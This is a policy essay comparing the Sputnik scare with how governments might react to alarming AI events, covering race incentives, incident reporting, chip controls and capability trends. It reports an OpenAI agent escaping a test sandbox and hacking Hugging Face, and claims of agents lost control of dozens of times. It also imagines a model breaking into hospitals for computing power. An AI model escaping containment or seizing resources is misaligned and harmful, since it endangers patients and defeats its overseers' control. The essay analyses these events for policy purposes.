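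Eisenhower and Khrushchev had no comparable channel in 1957. Washington and Moscow set up a direct line for emergencies only in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. It is plainly better to have a channel before a crisis, though the encryption findings would be a hard test for it. A government can gain by telling a rival about an accident that might spread, but it has much less reason to share a discovery that would help the rival read its messages, even if the same weakness exposes both countries' banks. The NSA briefed Britain, a close intelligence partner, but no public account up to 6 December mentions a briefing for China.

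### What was still unknown on 6 December

Nobody had said publicly which algorithms were affected or how much computing power an attack would need. The computing power matters more for judging the danger. An attack costing a few thousand dollars would be an emergency, but one that needed every data centre in the country for a decade would mainly be a reason to keep to the planned switch. According to the news site Bloomingbit, the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. The report narrowed the possibilities, but no official had confirmed it.

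It was also unclear whether all the companies had paused their research, as VandeHei says officials had asked, or whether anyone in another country had made the same discovery. NIST had not yet published its new timetable.

By 6 December, no poll had shown whether ordinary Americans were frightened. Soghoian wrote that people were panicking, but his examples came mostly from security experts and social media. In 1957, journalists and officials mistook the alarm around them for the mood of the country. Four days after Sputnik, the Senate hearings were still about seven weeks away and the creation of NASA almost a year away, so any comparable response to the encryption warning would not yet have happened by 6 December.

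## Which features of the reaction could recur after a frightening AI event

Seven features of the 1957 episode helped turn surprise into a race: a feat anyone could verify, a named rival, a feared ability inferred from a demonstrated one, proposals that were ready before the launch, groups that benefited from alarm, reassuring evidence that stayed secret, and institutions that outlasted the fear. Most of these features already exist around AI, though some could also lead governments to slow down.

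### A feat anyone could verify

Anyone with a suitable radio could confirm that Sputnik was in orbit. For this to recur, outsiders would have to be able to check what an AI system can do without trusting its maker, which they can once a company releases a model. In January 2025, people could download DeepSeek's model and test it themselves, which helps explain why so many commentators called it a Sputnik moment. The models behind the encryption warning of December 2026 were unreleased, so outsiders could not test them.

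Confirming a single achievement does not show who is ahead. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are often imprecise. Two governments could study the same model and disagree about the balance of power. Sputnik's launch left the same doubt in 1957, but satellite photographs of Soviet launch sites eventually settled it.

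### A named rival

Everyone knew that the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik. An AI event would have the same effect if officials could plausibly attribute it to a foreign competitor, and American politicians already see China as one. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was "to outrace them in innovation", and President Trump has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

China's public position is less clear. People's Daily Online's *Beyond Sputnik* (2026) rejects the comparison between DeepSeek and Sputnik and attributes it to Western analysts with a Cold War mentality. But the site belongs to the Communist Party's newspaper, which has an interest in making Chinese technology look unthreatening. In 2025 the newspaper published an article in which the computer scientist Gao Wen called AI a "strategic commanding height for competition among major powers". *Mutually Assured Deregulation*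 (Abiri, 2025), a law article on the idea of an AI race, quotes both Gao and Cruz.

Fear of a rival can make a country hurry even when the rival is not racing. Korolev hurried Sputnik because of an American launch that he had imagined. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, because it is not obviously talking or acting that way, at least in public. They add that the United States has not consistently behaved like a racer either, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China. But they warn that American talk of a race could push China into one.

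### An inference from a shown ability to a feared one

Americans inferred from Sputnik that the Soviet Union could put a warhead over Chicago. For an AI event to prompt a similar inference, it would have to resemble the feared ability closely enough for non-experts to treat it as proof. The encryption warning came close. When officials disclosed mathematical weaknesses, some people concluded that AI could already read their messages.

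People can also draw the wrong lesson from a real disaster. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to a book about the dangers of superintelligence, argues that an AI able to kill everyone would not make clumsy mistakes first. Any disaster that people survived would therefore almost certainly come from a much weaker system, and the survivors would have to infer the larger danger. In its hypothetical example, a terrorist uses AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies might respond that the real problem was AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build better AI to defend against pandemics.

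That scenario is plausible, but the argument for it is overstated. People might catch a dangerous system while it was still too weak to win, though experts disagree about how likely this is. Still, a disaster would not settle whether governments should race or slow down.

### Proposals ready before the event

Much of what the government adopted after Sputnik, such as the Army's satellite, had already been planned. Most of those plans called for doing more, whereas people have prepared plans for both racing and restraint in AI.

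In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants Congress to pass three bills on advanced chips as part of its annual defence bill. The three bills are meant to hold China back, so they would suit Congress whether it wanted to win a race or to have time to be careful.

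On the side of restraint, two members of the House have drafted a FRONTIER Act to regulate the most advanced models. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, has written a "Plan A" for an international slowdown and a "Plan B" for going as slowly as possible without losing to China. A frightened Congress could act quickly either to restrain AI or to speed it up. Its choice would depend heavily on who held power and what had frightened it.

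### Groups that gained from alarm

AI companies can gain from fear of China if it helps them avoid regulation, much as the armed services and several senators gained from fear of Soviet missiles. In March 2025, OpenAI warned the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and argued in the same document that state AI laws could undermine national security. Google asked for a federal law to override state rules on the most advanced models, and Anthropic wanted the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment.

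Abiri treats such statements as a strategy for escaping oversight. The companies may also believe them, as many Air Force officers believed their own missile estimates. Either way, officials have trouble judging the claims, because the companies know more about the technology than the government does.

Some of the industry's money went into politics through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. In *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, Stan (2026) reported in July that industry-backed super PACs were trying to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who pushed them.

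A Chinese breakthrough would strengthen AI companies' case for lighter rules, but a disaster involving an American model would weaken it. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a 2025 study by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, warns of a public backlash like those after the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which it says derailed nuclear energy for decades. The Air Force did not have to worry about such a backlash in 1957, because the rocket that caused the alarm was Soviet.

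### Reassuring evidence that stayed secret

Eisenhower could not show the public his U-2 photographs, and a company or government would face the same problem if it knew that an AI danger was smaller than people feared but could not safely explain why. Rendall and colleagues expect racing to make governments and companies more secretive. Egan and colleagues write that expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a few companies, and that voluntary arrangements for sharing information with the government will probably be inadequate.

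One remedy is to let trusted outsiders see the evidence. Amodei has proposed a law that would give independent evaluators roughly employee-level access at every leading AI company. They could confirm a company's account without publishing dangerous details. This would help with people willing to be reassured, but John F. Kennedy kept campaigning on the missile gap after officials briefed him on it privately in 1960.

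### Institutions that outlasted the fear

The missile force kept growing after the missile gap disappeared, and ARPA found other work when it lost its space programmes. The response to an AI scare would also outlast the scare if it produced organisations with money and a broad purpose, or laws that were hard to repeal.

The Super Intelligence Force is so far a weak example of a response that might become permanent, because a task force is easier to dissolve than an agency with its own laboratories. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force will consult consumers, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. A better example is the ten-year ban on state regulation of AI that the House of Representatives passed in May 2025. Supporters argued that the United States would otherwise lose the race to China.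 Had the Senate agreed, the ban would have lasted until 2035 even if the fear of China had faded within months.

Different governments would also probably respond to the same fright in different ways. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) compares the United States, the European Union and China, and finds that all three describe AI as a security threat but govern it in their own established ways. The American response to Sputnik also relied on an existing institution. In 1958, Eisenhower built NASA around an aeronautics committee that dated from 1915.

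### Whether rivalry makes states drop safeguards

Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the willingness to give up safety rules in order to win the AI race. Its supporters believe that gaining a month does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. They expect to win and then write the rules from a position of strength. Abiri argues that the sacrifice makes sense only if technological leads last, regulation seriously slows innovation, and the country ends up safer overall.

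His best evidence is how quickly the performance gap between American and Chinese systems narrowed, from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. If a lead disappears that quickly, it is a poor reason to give up lasting protections. But a gap in test scores doesn't show how many months ahead one side is, and in November 2026 Amodei still put American companies as much as six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Someone who expects the decisive breakthrough within those months will still want the lead.

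Abiri's claim that good regulation often helps innovation is less well supported, since much of the research behind it concerns environmental rules. He greatly overstates the effect of such rules when he says they "created Tesla and BYD." On security, he argues that deregulation would spread tools for disinformation and biological weapons, and eventually leave governments with AI they could not control.

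Abiri documents the American side of the pattern well. Trump cancelled his predecessor's AI order in 2025, calling its requirements a threat to American technological leadership. His evidence for China is weaker, as Abiri partly acknowledges. China's 2023 rules for AI that generates text and images dropped a licensing requirement from the draft but kept security assessments and strict controls on content.

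Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race: the United States could lose, the race could start a war, or people could lose control of AI altogether. A race would leave less time for work on alignment (making AI pursue the goals its makers intend) and make it harder for China and the United States to cooperate on it. Careless developers might also finish first.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that if the United States had a healthy lead, it could use some of it for safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would not attack first and that Washington would choose to use the lead that way. The second assumption seems especially doubtful, because a government that had justified every shortcut by the need to stay ahead would find it hard to stop.

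Sputnik only partly supports these arguments. The alarm of 1957 mostly sped up spending, and few of the laws that followed removed safety rules. The Apollo fire is the closest example of haste undermining safety, but similar accidents have happened without a race.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a mathematical model to explain why a warning shot might not slow a race to AGI. The warning might convince both sides that a disaster would be costlier than they had thought. But a disaster would hurt both of them, whoever caused it, so its cost counts against following as well as leading. A simplified version of the reasoning is:

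Advantage of leading = extra prize for winning + (chance that the rival's AI causes a disaster − chance that one's own does) × cost of a disaster

If a government thinks a disaster is equally likely whichever side leads, a warning shot does not change the value of leading. Suppose instead that the prize is worth 10, the harm from a disaster is 100, and the government puts the risk at 20 percent if its rival leads and 10 percent if it leads itself. Leading is then worth 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 20. If a warning shot triples the expected harm from a disaster to 300, leading is worth 40. A government that thinks a disaster is less likely under its own lead therefore has more reason to race after the scare.

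This comparison leaves out the possibility that both sides slow down together. A warning shot could also change the risk estimates. If an American system caused the accident, American officials might raise their estimate of their own risk to 30 percent, and leading would then be worth 10 − 0.1 × 300 = −20. The model's main prediction therefore applies best to a government that blames someone else for the accident. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* also allows that a severe enough event could lead governments to make companies pay for the harm they cause, which would change the incentives.

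### Evidence that alarm can produce caution

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in the November 2026 midterms, and many voters wanted limits on AI. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres went against the industry. Super PACs favouring light regulation spent $27.9 million, while those supporting AI safety or populist opposition to AI companies spent $44.4 million. No comparable campaign spent money to slow American missile development in 1957.

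The election results are easy to overinterpret. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But the question combined two subjects, and someone who opposes a data centre may be worried about electricity bills rather than AI. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided few votes outside certain local contests.

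Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, which Public First, an opposing group, called "a crushing blow" to the industry. Many of those Republicans would probably have lost anyway in such a good year for Democrats, so the industry's behaviour before the vote is more telling. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reported in October that the industry's super PACs were changing tactics because of a backlash in both parties.

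Hashim expects Congress to pass a law stronger than the FRONTIER Act in early 2027, requiring testing and government approval of the most powerful models, though Trump would still have to sign it. If he does, years of growing concern will have produced caution in a country that also believes it is in a race. But no single frightening event would have preceded the law, so it would not show how the same voters would respond to a sudden shock, especially one from China.

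On 30 November, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. He said this would give the company time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. He called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A company in a race can evidently slow down by choice, but Amodei said that no security incident had prompted this delay, so it was not a reaction to a scare.

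The delay may also have little effect. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland works for the AI Futures Project, which wants a much longer pause, but he says his model probably understates the delay only slightly. He is more hopeful about Anthropic's experiment of waiting 14 days before using each new leading model to improve the next ones. If Anthropic kept doing this as progress accelerated, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later.

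In his essay, Amodei rejects a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he also argues that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China.

A 2026 forum essay uses Sputnik as its model of a warning shot. It argues that Americans already knew about Soviet advances but understood what they meant only when the satellite appeared, and it expresses hope that an AI event might have the same effect. It also concedes that Americans responded to Sputnik with a sprint, and that people who want to speed up AI could use a scare just as well as those who want caution.

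Sputnik was a rival's success and made Americans hurry, whereas Three Mile Island was an accident at home and made them wary of nuclear power. Two cases cannot establish a rule, but they suggest that the type of event affects the reaction at least as much as how frightening it is. A backlash can also be a poor response to danger, since it may stop useful work along with harmful work.

### What governments can change beforehand

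Governments can decide before a frightening AI event who must report a problem and who will examine it. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that, before releasing an advanced model, a company write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable danger. Any later event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident. The company would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours, and the agency could investigate and order all relevant companies to fix the problem. Ortega takes these powers from American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research.

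This would define an incident while people were still calm, and it would catch near misses. But it covers only publicly released models, so it would have missed the encryption weaknesses. Amodei's proposal would apply earlier, requiring a risk assessment whenever a company started training a new leading model or using one internally. It would also require companies to disclose serious incidents to the public. If reports went only to an agency, the public could be caught by surprise as it was in 1957, when officials expected a Soviet satellite but almost nobody else did.

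More incident reporting could also give newspapers more to exaggerate. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) recommends tools that flag incidents which attract great attention but do little harm. It also recommends that governments focus on problems that are spreading quickly or are uncontrolled. Such a system might have helped officials in 1957, who mistook the amount of news coverage for the public mood.

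Planning for specific emergencies could change which proposals are ready when one occurs. Egan and colleagues want agencies to prepare responses to different AI scenarios, rehearse them with companies and review what went wrong after each incident. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) finds that governments already have safety institutes, reporting rules and risk registers, but that no existing guide connects a wide range of possible crises with the abilities needed to handle them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also recommends emergency plans, along with safeguards against governments misusing AI. Those safeguards are worth having before a crisis, because frightened legislatures tend to hand over power quickly.

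China has also begun preparing for AI emergencies. In April 2025, Xi Jinping called for systems of "early risk warning and emergency response" for AI, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Chinese law divides emergencies into preparation, monitoring, response and recovery, and a national standards committee has applied these stages to AI. Egan and colleagues want the United States to discuss good incident response even with adversaries. Rendall and colleagues would also share solutions to alignment, just as the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Alignment solutions are easier to share than methods of breaking codes, because no country benefits when its rival loses control of an AI system.

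Changing who gains from alarm is harder. Liability would help a little, because a company that expected to pay for its accidents would have less reason to treat every scare as an argument for going faster. Amodei wants any federal law to leave existing liability in place, so that a company could not escape paying for careless harm just by showing it had followed the rules.

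## How an AI incident would differ from Sputnik

In July 2026 the United States had a frightening AI event that no rival country had caused. OpenAI announced on 21 July that one of its AI agents, a program that carries out tasks without step-by-step instructions, had escaped from an isolated testing environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. The agent used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Politicians reacted very differently from those who responded to Sputnik in 1957.

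### A failure at home

Within two days, House members had unveiled two bills. One would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). The other, the FRONTIER Act, proposes audits and transparency reports for developers of the most advanced models. Its sponsors took it from a broader bill, the Great American AI Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). As in 1957, somebody already had a proposal ready, but the FRONTIER Act called for more control instead of more speed.

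The bills then slowed down. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia wanted a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September and add language on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In September, senators from both parties demanded information from OpenAI (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach*, 2026). But at the end of that month, House Speaker Mike Johnson pledged "steady hands" and no legislation (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, 118 days after the company disclosed the hack, which is about as long as the United States took to launch a satellite after Sputnik.

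A government can respond to a rival's success by trying to match it, but a failure at home leaves it with nothing to match. People ask instead who was to blame and how to prevent a repeat, and answering those questions takes longer than ordering a rocket. The Hugging Face case suggests that a domestic failure moves politicians slightly towards restraint, though it was only one incident and a more harmful one might have a stronger effect.

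### When going faster adds to the danger

Sputnik harmed nobody, and launching American satellites sooner could not make the Soviet one more dangerous. After an AI accident, developing AI faster could cause another. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state that loses control of its AI "in a hurried bid for superiority" endangers every other state too. The American missile build-up also increased the danger it was meant to reduce, but only because Soviet leaders chose to respond to it, whereas a badly controlled AI could do harm without any decision by an enemy.

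This is a good reason for caution, but people can avoid drawing that lesson by blaming one careless company. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, made this harder when he said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. That defence may help OpenAI in court, but it also supports the case for rules that cover every lab.

Even funding for safety can speed up the deployment of AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues in which investment in safety can raise the overall risk, because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. In the model, races between closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous. A government that responded to an accident by funding safety research alone might therefore improve safety less than it expected.

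### Private money and public levers

Four days after Sputnik, Eisenhower could order the Army to prepare a rocket because the government owned the rocket and employed the engineers. Today companies own the strongest AI models and most of the computers that run them. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2025 that corporations were already funding several "AI Manhattan Projects".

By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*, citing Bloomberg's count. NASA's budget peaked at about $51 billion in 2021 prices. The figures are not directly comparable, because the companies' total includes leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items. Still, federal money would clearly make less difference to AI than it made to space in 1958.

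The companies will owe much of this money whether or not they release new models, so they have a strong reason to resist a long pause after any incident. A government that wants to change their pace has to rely mainly on chips, energy, secrecy and rules.

Chips are probably the strongest of these levers, because they are physical objects and only a few companies make the best ones. They also give the United States leverage over Chinese AI that it never had over Korolev, whose rocket needed nothing American. But chips are harder for inspectors to detect than uranium, because they give off no radiation. Chip controls are also less effective once someone has copied a finished model's weights, the numbers that training produces.

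Control over energy works more slowly. Officials can speed up or delay a data centre by deciding when it gets power, but this has little effect on models that companies have already trained.

Two weeks after the Hugging Face disclosure, the administration was already developing secret safety measures with the companies, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*. Lawmakers attacked its strategy as "ad-hoc". The companies also wanted to keep their federal contracts, which gives the government some influence as a customer. But secrecy may not preserve a lead for long. Hatz cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who notes that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project and expects rival AI teams to stay close behind even with security as tight as at Los Alamos.

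In 1958 the government influenced technology mainly by funding it, which mostly sped it up. Today it can also use energy policy and regulation, which can either speed up AI development or slow it down. A government afraid of China could approve power plants and drop safety rules, and one afraid of its own companies could do the reverse. The type of incident therefore matters more now than it did in 1957.

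### Evidence that stays in dispute

Anyone with a suitable radio could hear Sputnik, but almost four months after the Hugging Face disclosure, California and OpenAI were still arguing about how many similar incidents there had been. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state alleges OpenAI officials told Bonta's office they had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and then refused to provide details of all the incidents. OpenAI says it has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and has published technical and independent reports.

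Each side has a case to win. The number 80 also means little without a definition of losing control, because the same count could include an agent that ignores one instruction in a test and one that breaks into another company.

Giving outside evaluators access helps only partly. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR shared its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure what it showed.

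The Council on Foreign Relations' *Mind the Gaps* (2026) describes a widening gap between the most advanced models, which companies guard closely, and the ones the public can use. As that gap widens, more of the evidence about an AI incident may be out of public view.

A long dispute over an AI incident would usually help whoever wants to carry on as before, which for AI companies means continuing to speed up. In 1957, uncertainty added to the alarm, because nobody could count the Soviet missiles and many Americans assumed the worst of an enemy. Americans today might give an American AI company the benefit of the doubt.

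### A year of lawmaking

Congress took nearly a year after Sputnik to create NASA and pass the education act, and the Moon landing came almost twelve years after the launch. AI changes much faster. METR measures it by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons on METR's tasks, most of which involve software, are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate:

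Growth in time horizon after t months = 2^(t ÷ 3.6)

| Event after Sputnik | Time since launch | Growth in AI time horizon over the same period |
|---|---|---|
| First American satellite | 119 days | about 2-fold |
| Education act signed | 11 months | about 8-fold |
| NASA opens | 12 months | about 10-fold |

Public models now manage tasks of up to 27 hours. If the trend continued for a year, their successors would manage tasks of 270 hours, or almost seven working weeks, by the time a new agency opened. The same trend would give about 39 doublings between Sputnik and the Moon landing, which is a good reason not to extrapolate that far.

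The doubling time seems more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of METR's data that allows for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version, while the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

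A tenfold increase in task length also does not always mean the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

The strongest doubts concern everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's figures with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The forecast length of tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time was 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's. If performance on real work improved at METR's rate from a lower starting point, a factor of 33 would mean a delay of about 18 months. Naam finds that the gap is growing, so performance on real work is probably improving more slowly than that. But even if the length of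 tasks that models can complete doubled only every seven months, it would more than triple in a year.

When a technology changes as fast as AI, presidents and companies have an advantage over legislatures because they can act sooner. Investments that take years to produce results also become less useful. A student who started a four-year degree in 2027 because of an AI scare would graduate in 2031, when the problem might look very different. Congress could still write laws that stay relevant, for example by requiring companies to test each new system rather than writing a list of today's dangerous abilities into the law.

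### Whether calm would be right again

Eisenhower was right to stay calm, but that does not mean the next alarm will also be exaggerated, because the weaknesses of the early Soviet missiles have no bearing on AI.

Some experts are more alarmed than they used to be. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that experts who see AI speeding up AI research think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. Naam's data give reason to doubt such forecasts, but they are much less reassuring than Eisenhower's photographs of Soviet missile sites, because they show that AI is less useful at work than some people predicted but don't show that it is safe.

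Eisenhower had political reasons to play down Sputnik but had no commercial interest in satellites, whereas the companies that know the most about the strongest AI models also sell them.

Underestimating the threat was also less risky in 1957. Missiles took years to build, and Eisenhower could have sped up American production if later photographs had shown many Soviet launch sites. Officials who underestimated an AI threat might have only months to correct the mistake. Having so little time would be a reason to take precautions that they would have little reason to regret if the danger turned out to be small, such as better containment of models under test. It would be a reason to race only if the danger came from a rival's lead.

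### Two invented incidents

Suppose that in the spring of 2027 attackers stop card payments at several American banks for two days. Investigators find that the attackers used a Chinese model that anyone can download. Nobody dies, and nobody knows who the attackers are.

If attackers used a Chinese AI model against American banks, the public would learn where the model came from before learning who the attackers were. Researchers could download the model and reproduce part of the attack within days, giving the country a demonstration similar to Sputnik's radio beeps. Many politicians would blame China, even though the attackers might turn out to be American criminals. American AI companies would say that only better American models could protect the banks.

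Congress would probably tighten controls on chips, because lawmakers already have bills for this. People who want faster approval of data centres or fewer state AI rules would try to add their own proposals. Some of the money would be well spent on improving the banks' defences, but chip controls cannot undo the release of a model that thousands of people have already copied. The race would probably speed up.

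Suppose instead that an American company loses control of an unreleased model during a test. The model breaks into a hospital chain's computers to get more computing power. Surgeons have to cancel operations for four days, and two patients die.

The company admits the intrusion but blames an employee who set up the test badly. Outsiders cannot examine the model, so the argument about the cause lasts for months. Families and state governments sue. The sponsors of the shutdown and containment bills try again to pass them, and after two deaths congressional leaders find it harder to offer only reassurance. Other AI companies say their own tests are safer and that a general halt would let China take the lead.

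Congress would probably pass rules on testing and containment but leave the pace of development to the companies. A real slowdown might take a second accident at a different company, because the first could be blamed on one firm's carelessness.

Small changes could reverse these reactions. If the bank attackers had used a stolen American model, the debate would turn to security at American companies. If the escaped model had broken into hospitals in Shanghai, people in Beijing would see it as an attack by a rival's AI, and China might have the Sputnik shock instead.

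Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project if they fear that it will succeed or that the rival will lose control of it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it could be stable. But that stability depends on governments understanding what they see, and one that mistook an accident for an attack might sabotage a project that posed no threat.

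### The argument over "Sputnik moment"

Commentators have argued about the phrase since January 2025, when news of DeepSeek's R1 model cut the chipmaker Nvidia's share price by 17 percent.

The best case for the comparison is political. In The Irish Times' *Will the US respond to AI rivals*, Stuart Mathieson calls AI "an obvious Sputnik analogue" and shows that the reaction to Sputnik reached even biology teaching. The 1956 edition of *Modern Biology*, a leading American textbook, had removed every reference to human evolution. In 1963 a national group published three new biology texts built around evolution, and within five years half of American secondary pupils were using one of them. Defenders of the comparison can accept that AI is private, fast-moving and hard to verify, and still argue that a country that feels overtaken will reconsider things it has avoided for years.

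However, Mathieson also calls the climate emergency a Sputnik analogue. Climate change had no launch date and no single rival behind it. If the comparison covers every serious problem that needs political will, it cannot help predict how governments will respond to a particular one.

Yasir Atalan argues against the Sputnik comparison in *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. He says the Soviet Union built Sputnik largely without American help, whereas Chinese AI depends on American chips and research, and each country builds on the other's published work. He also thinks AI advances through many small improvements rather than a single demonstration.

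The first of these arguments is stronger. A country that supplies its rival's chips is in a very different position from the United States under Eisenhower, even if Atalan is right that restrictions also push Chinese companies to find ways around them. The second overlooks how the space race developed. The Soviets followed Sputnik 1 with a heavier satellite, a probe and a cosmonaut, and Americans treated each as a separate shock. Atalan himself warns that the next Chinese breakthrough could be a Sputnik moment if Washington doesn't invest more in AI and change its export controls. He therefore disagrees with the comparison's defenders mainly about when it will apply.

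People's Daily Online prefers the phrase "DeepSeek Moment", which it uses for cheap technology that China shares with the world. It argues that the rivalry after Sputnik kept advanced technology inside hostile blocs and that American chip restrictions make a similar mistake. It also cites Xi Jinping's view that AI should be a global public good. DeepSeek's decision to let anyone download its model gives this some support. But the article opens by listing hypersonic systems, which are mainly weapons, among China's breakthroughs. Chinese companies would also gain if the chip restrictions ended.

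Even so, the Chinese objection to the label has some merit. An American who calls a Chinese model a Sputnik is treating it as a threat and suggesting that the answer is to catch up.

### What historical comparisons can support

Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. She found that a comparison can be useful even when the two technologies differ greatly. It can supply concepts, such as deterrence, or warnings about policies that failed. It can also make bold ideas respectable. After the Second World War, for example, governments seriously discussed the Baruch Plan, an American proposal to hand dangerous nuclear work to an international body.

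The Soviet Union rejected that plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance, according to one of the works Hatz reviewed. The events of 1946 could be a better guide than those of 1957 to an AI accident that frightened Washington and Beijing equally, because such an accident might create a similar opening for cooperation and a similar suspicion that one side wanted to keep its lead.

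Hatz also lists the limits of this kind of reasoning. Nobody can rerun history without the event, the record may be biased, and a single case cannot establish a general rule. She adds that AI may change so quickly that the most relevant comparison shifts before researchers can publish.

Her review probably makes such comparisons look somewhat more useful than they are. She included only works that drew lessons from nuclear history and examined a nuclear case or theory closely enough. Writers who thought the comparison was worthless had little reason to write such a paper.

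Barnhart uses the space race to argue that the pursuit of prestige may also drive competition between the United States and China in AI. This argument does not depend on AI being like a satellite, and it could help explain a contest to release the most impressive model. It explains much less about the aftermath of an accident, since no government gains prestige from losing control of its own AI.
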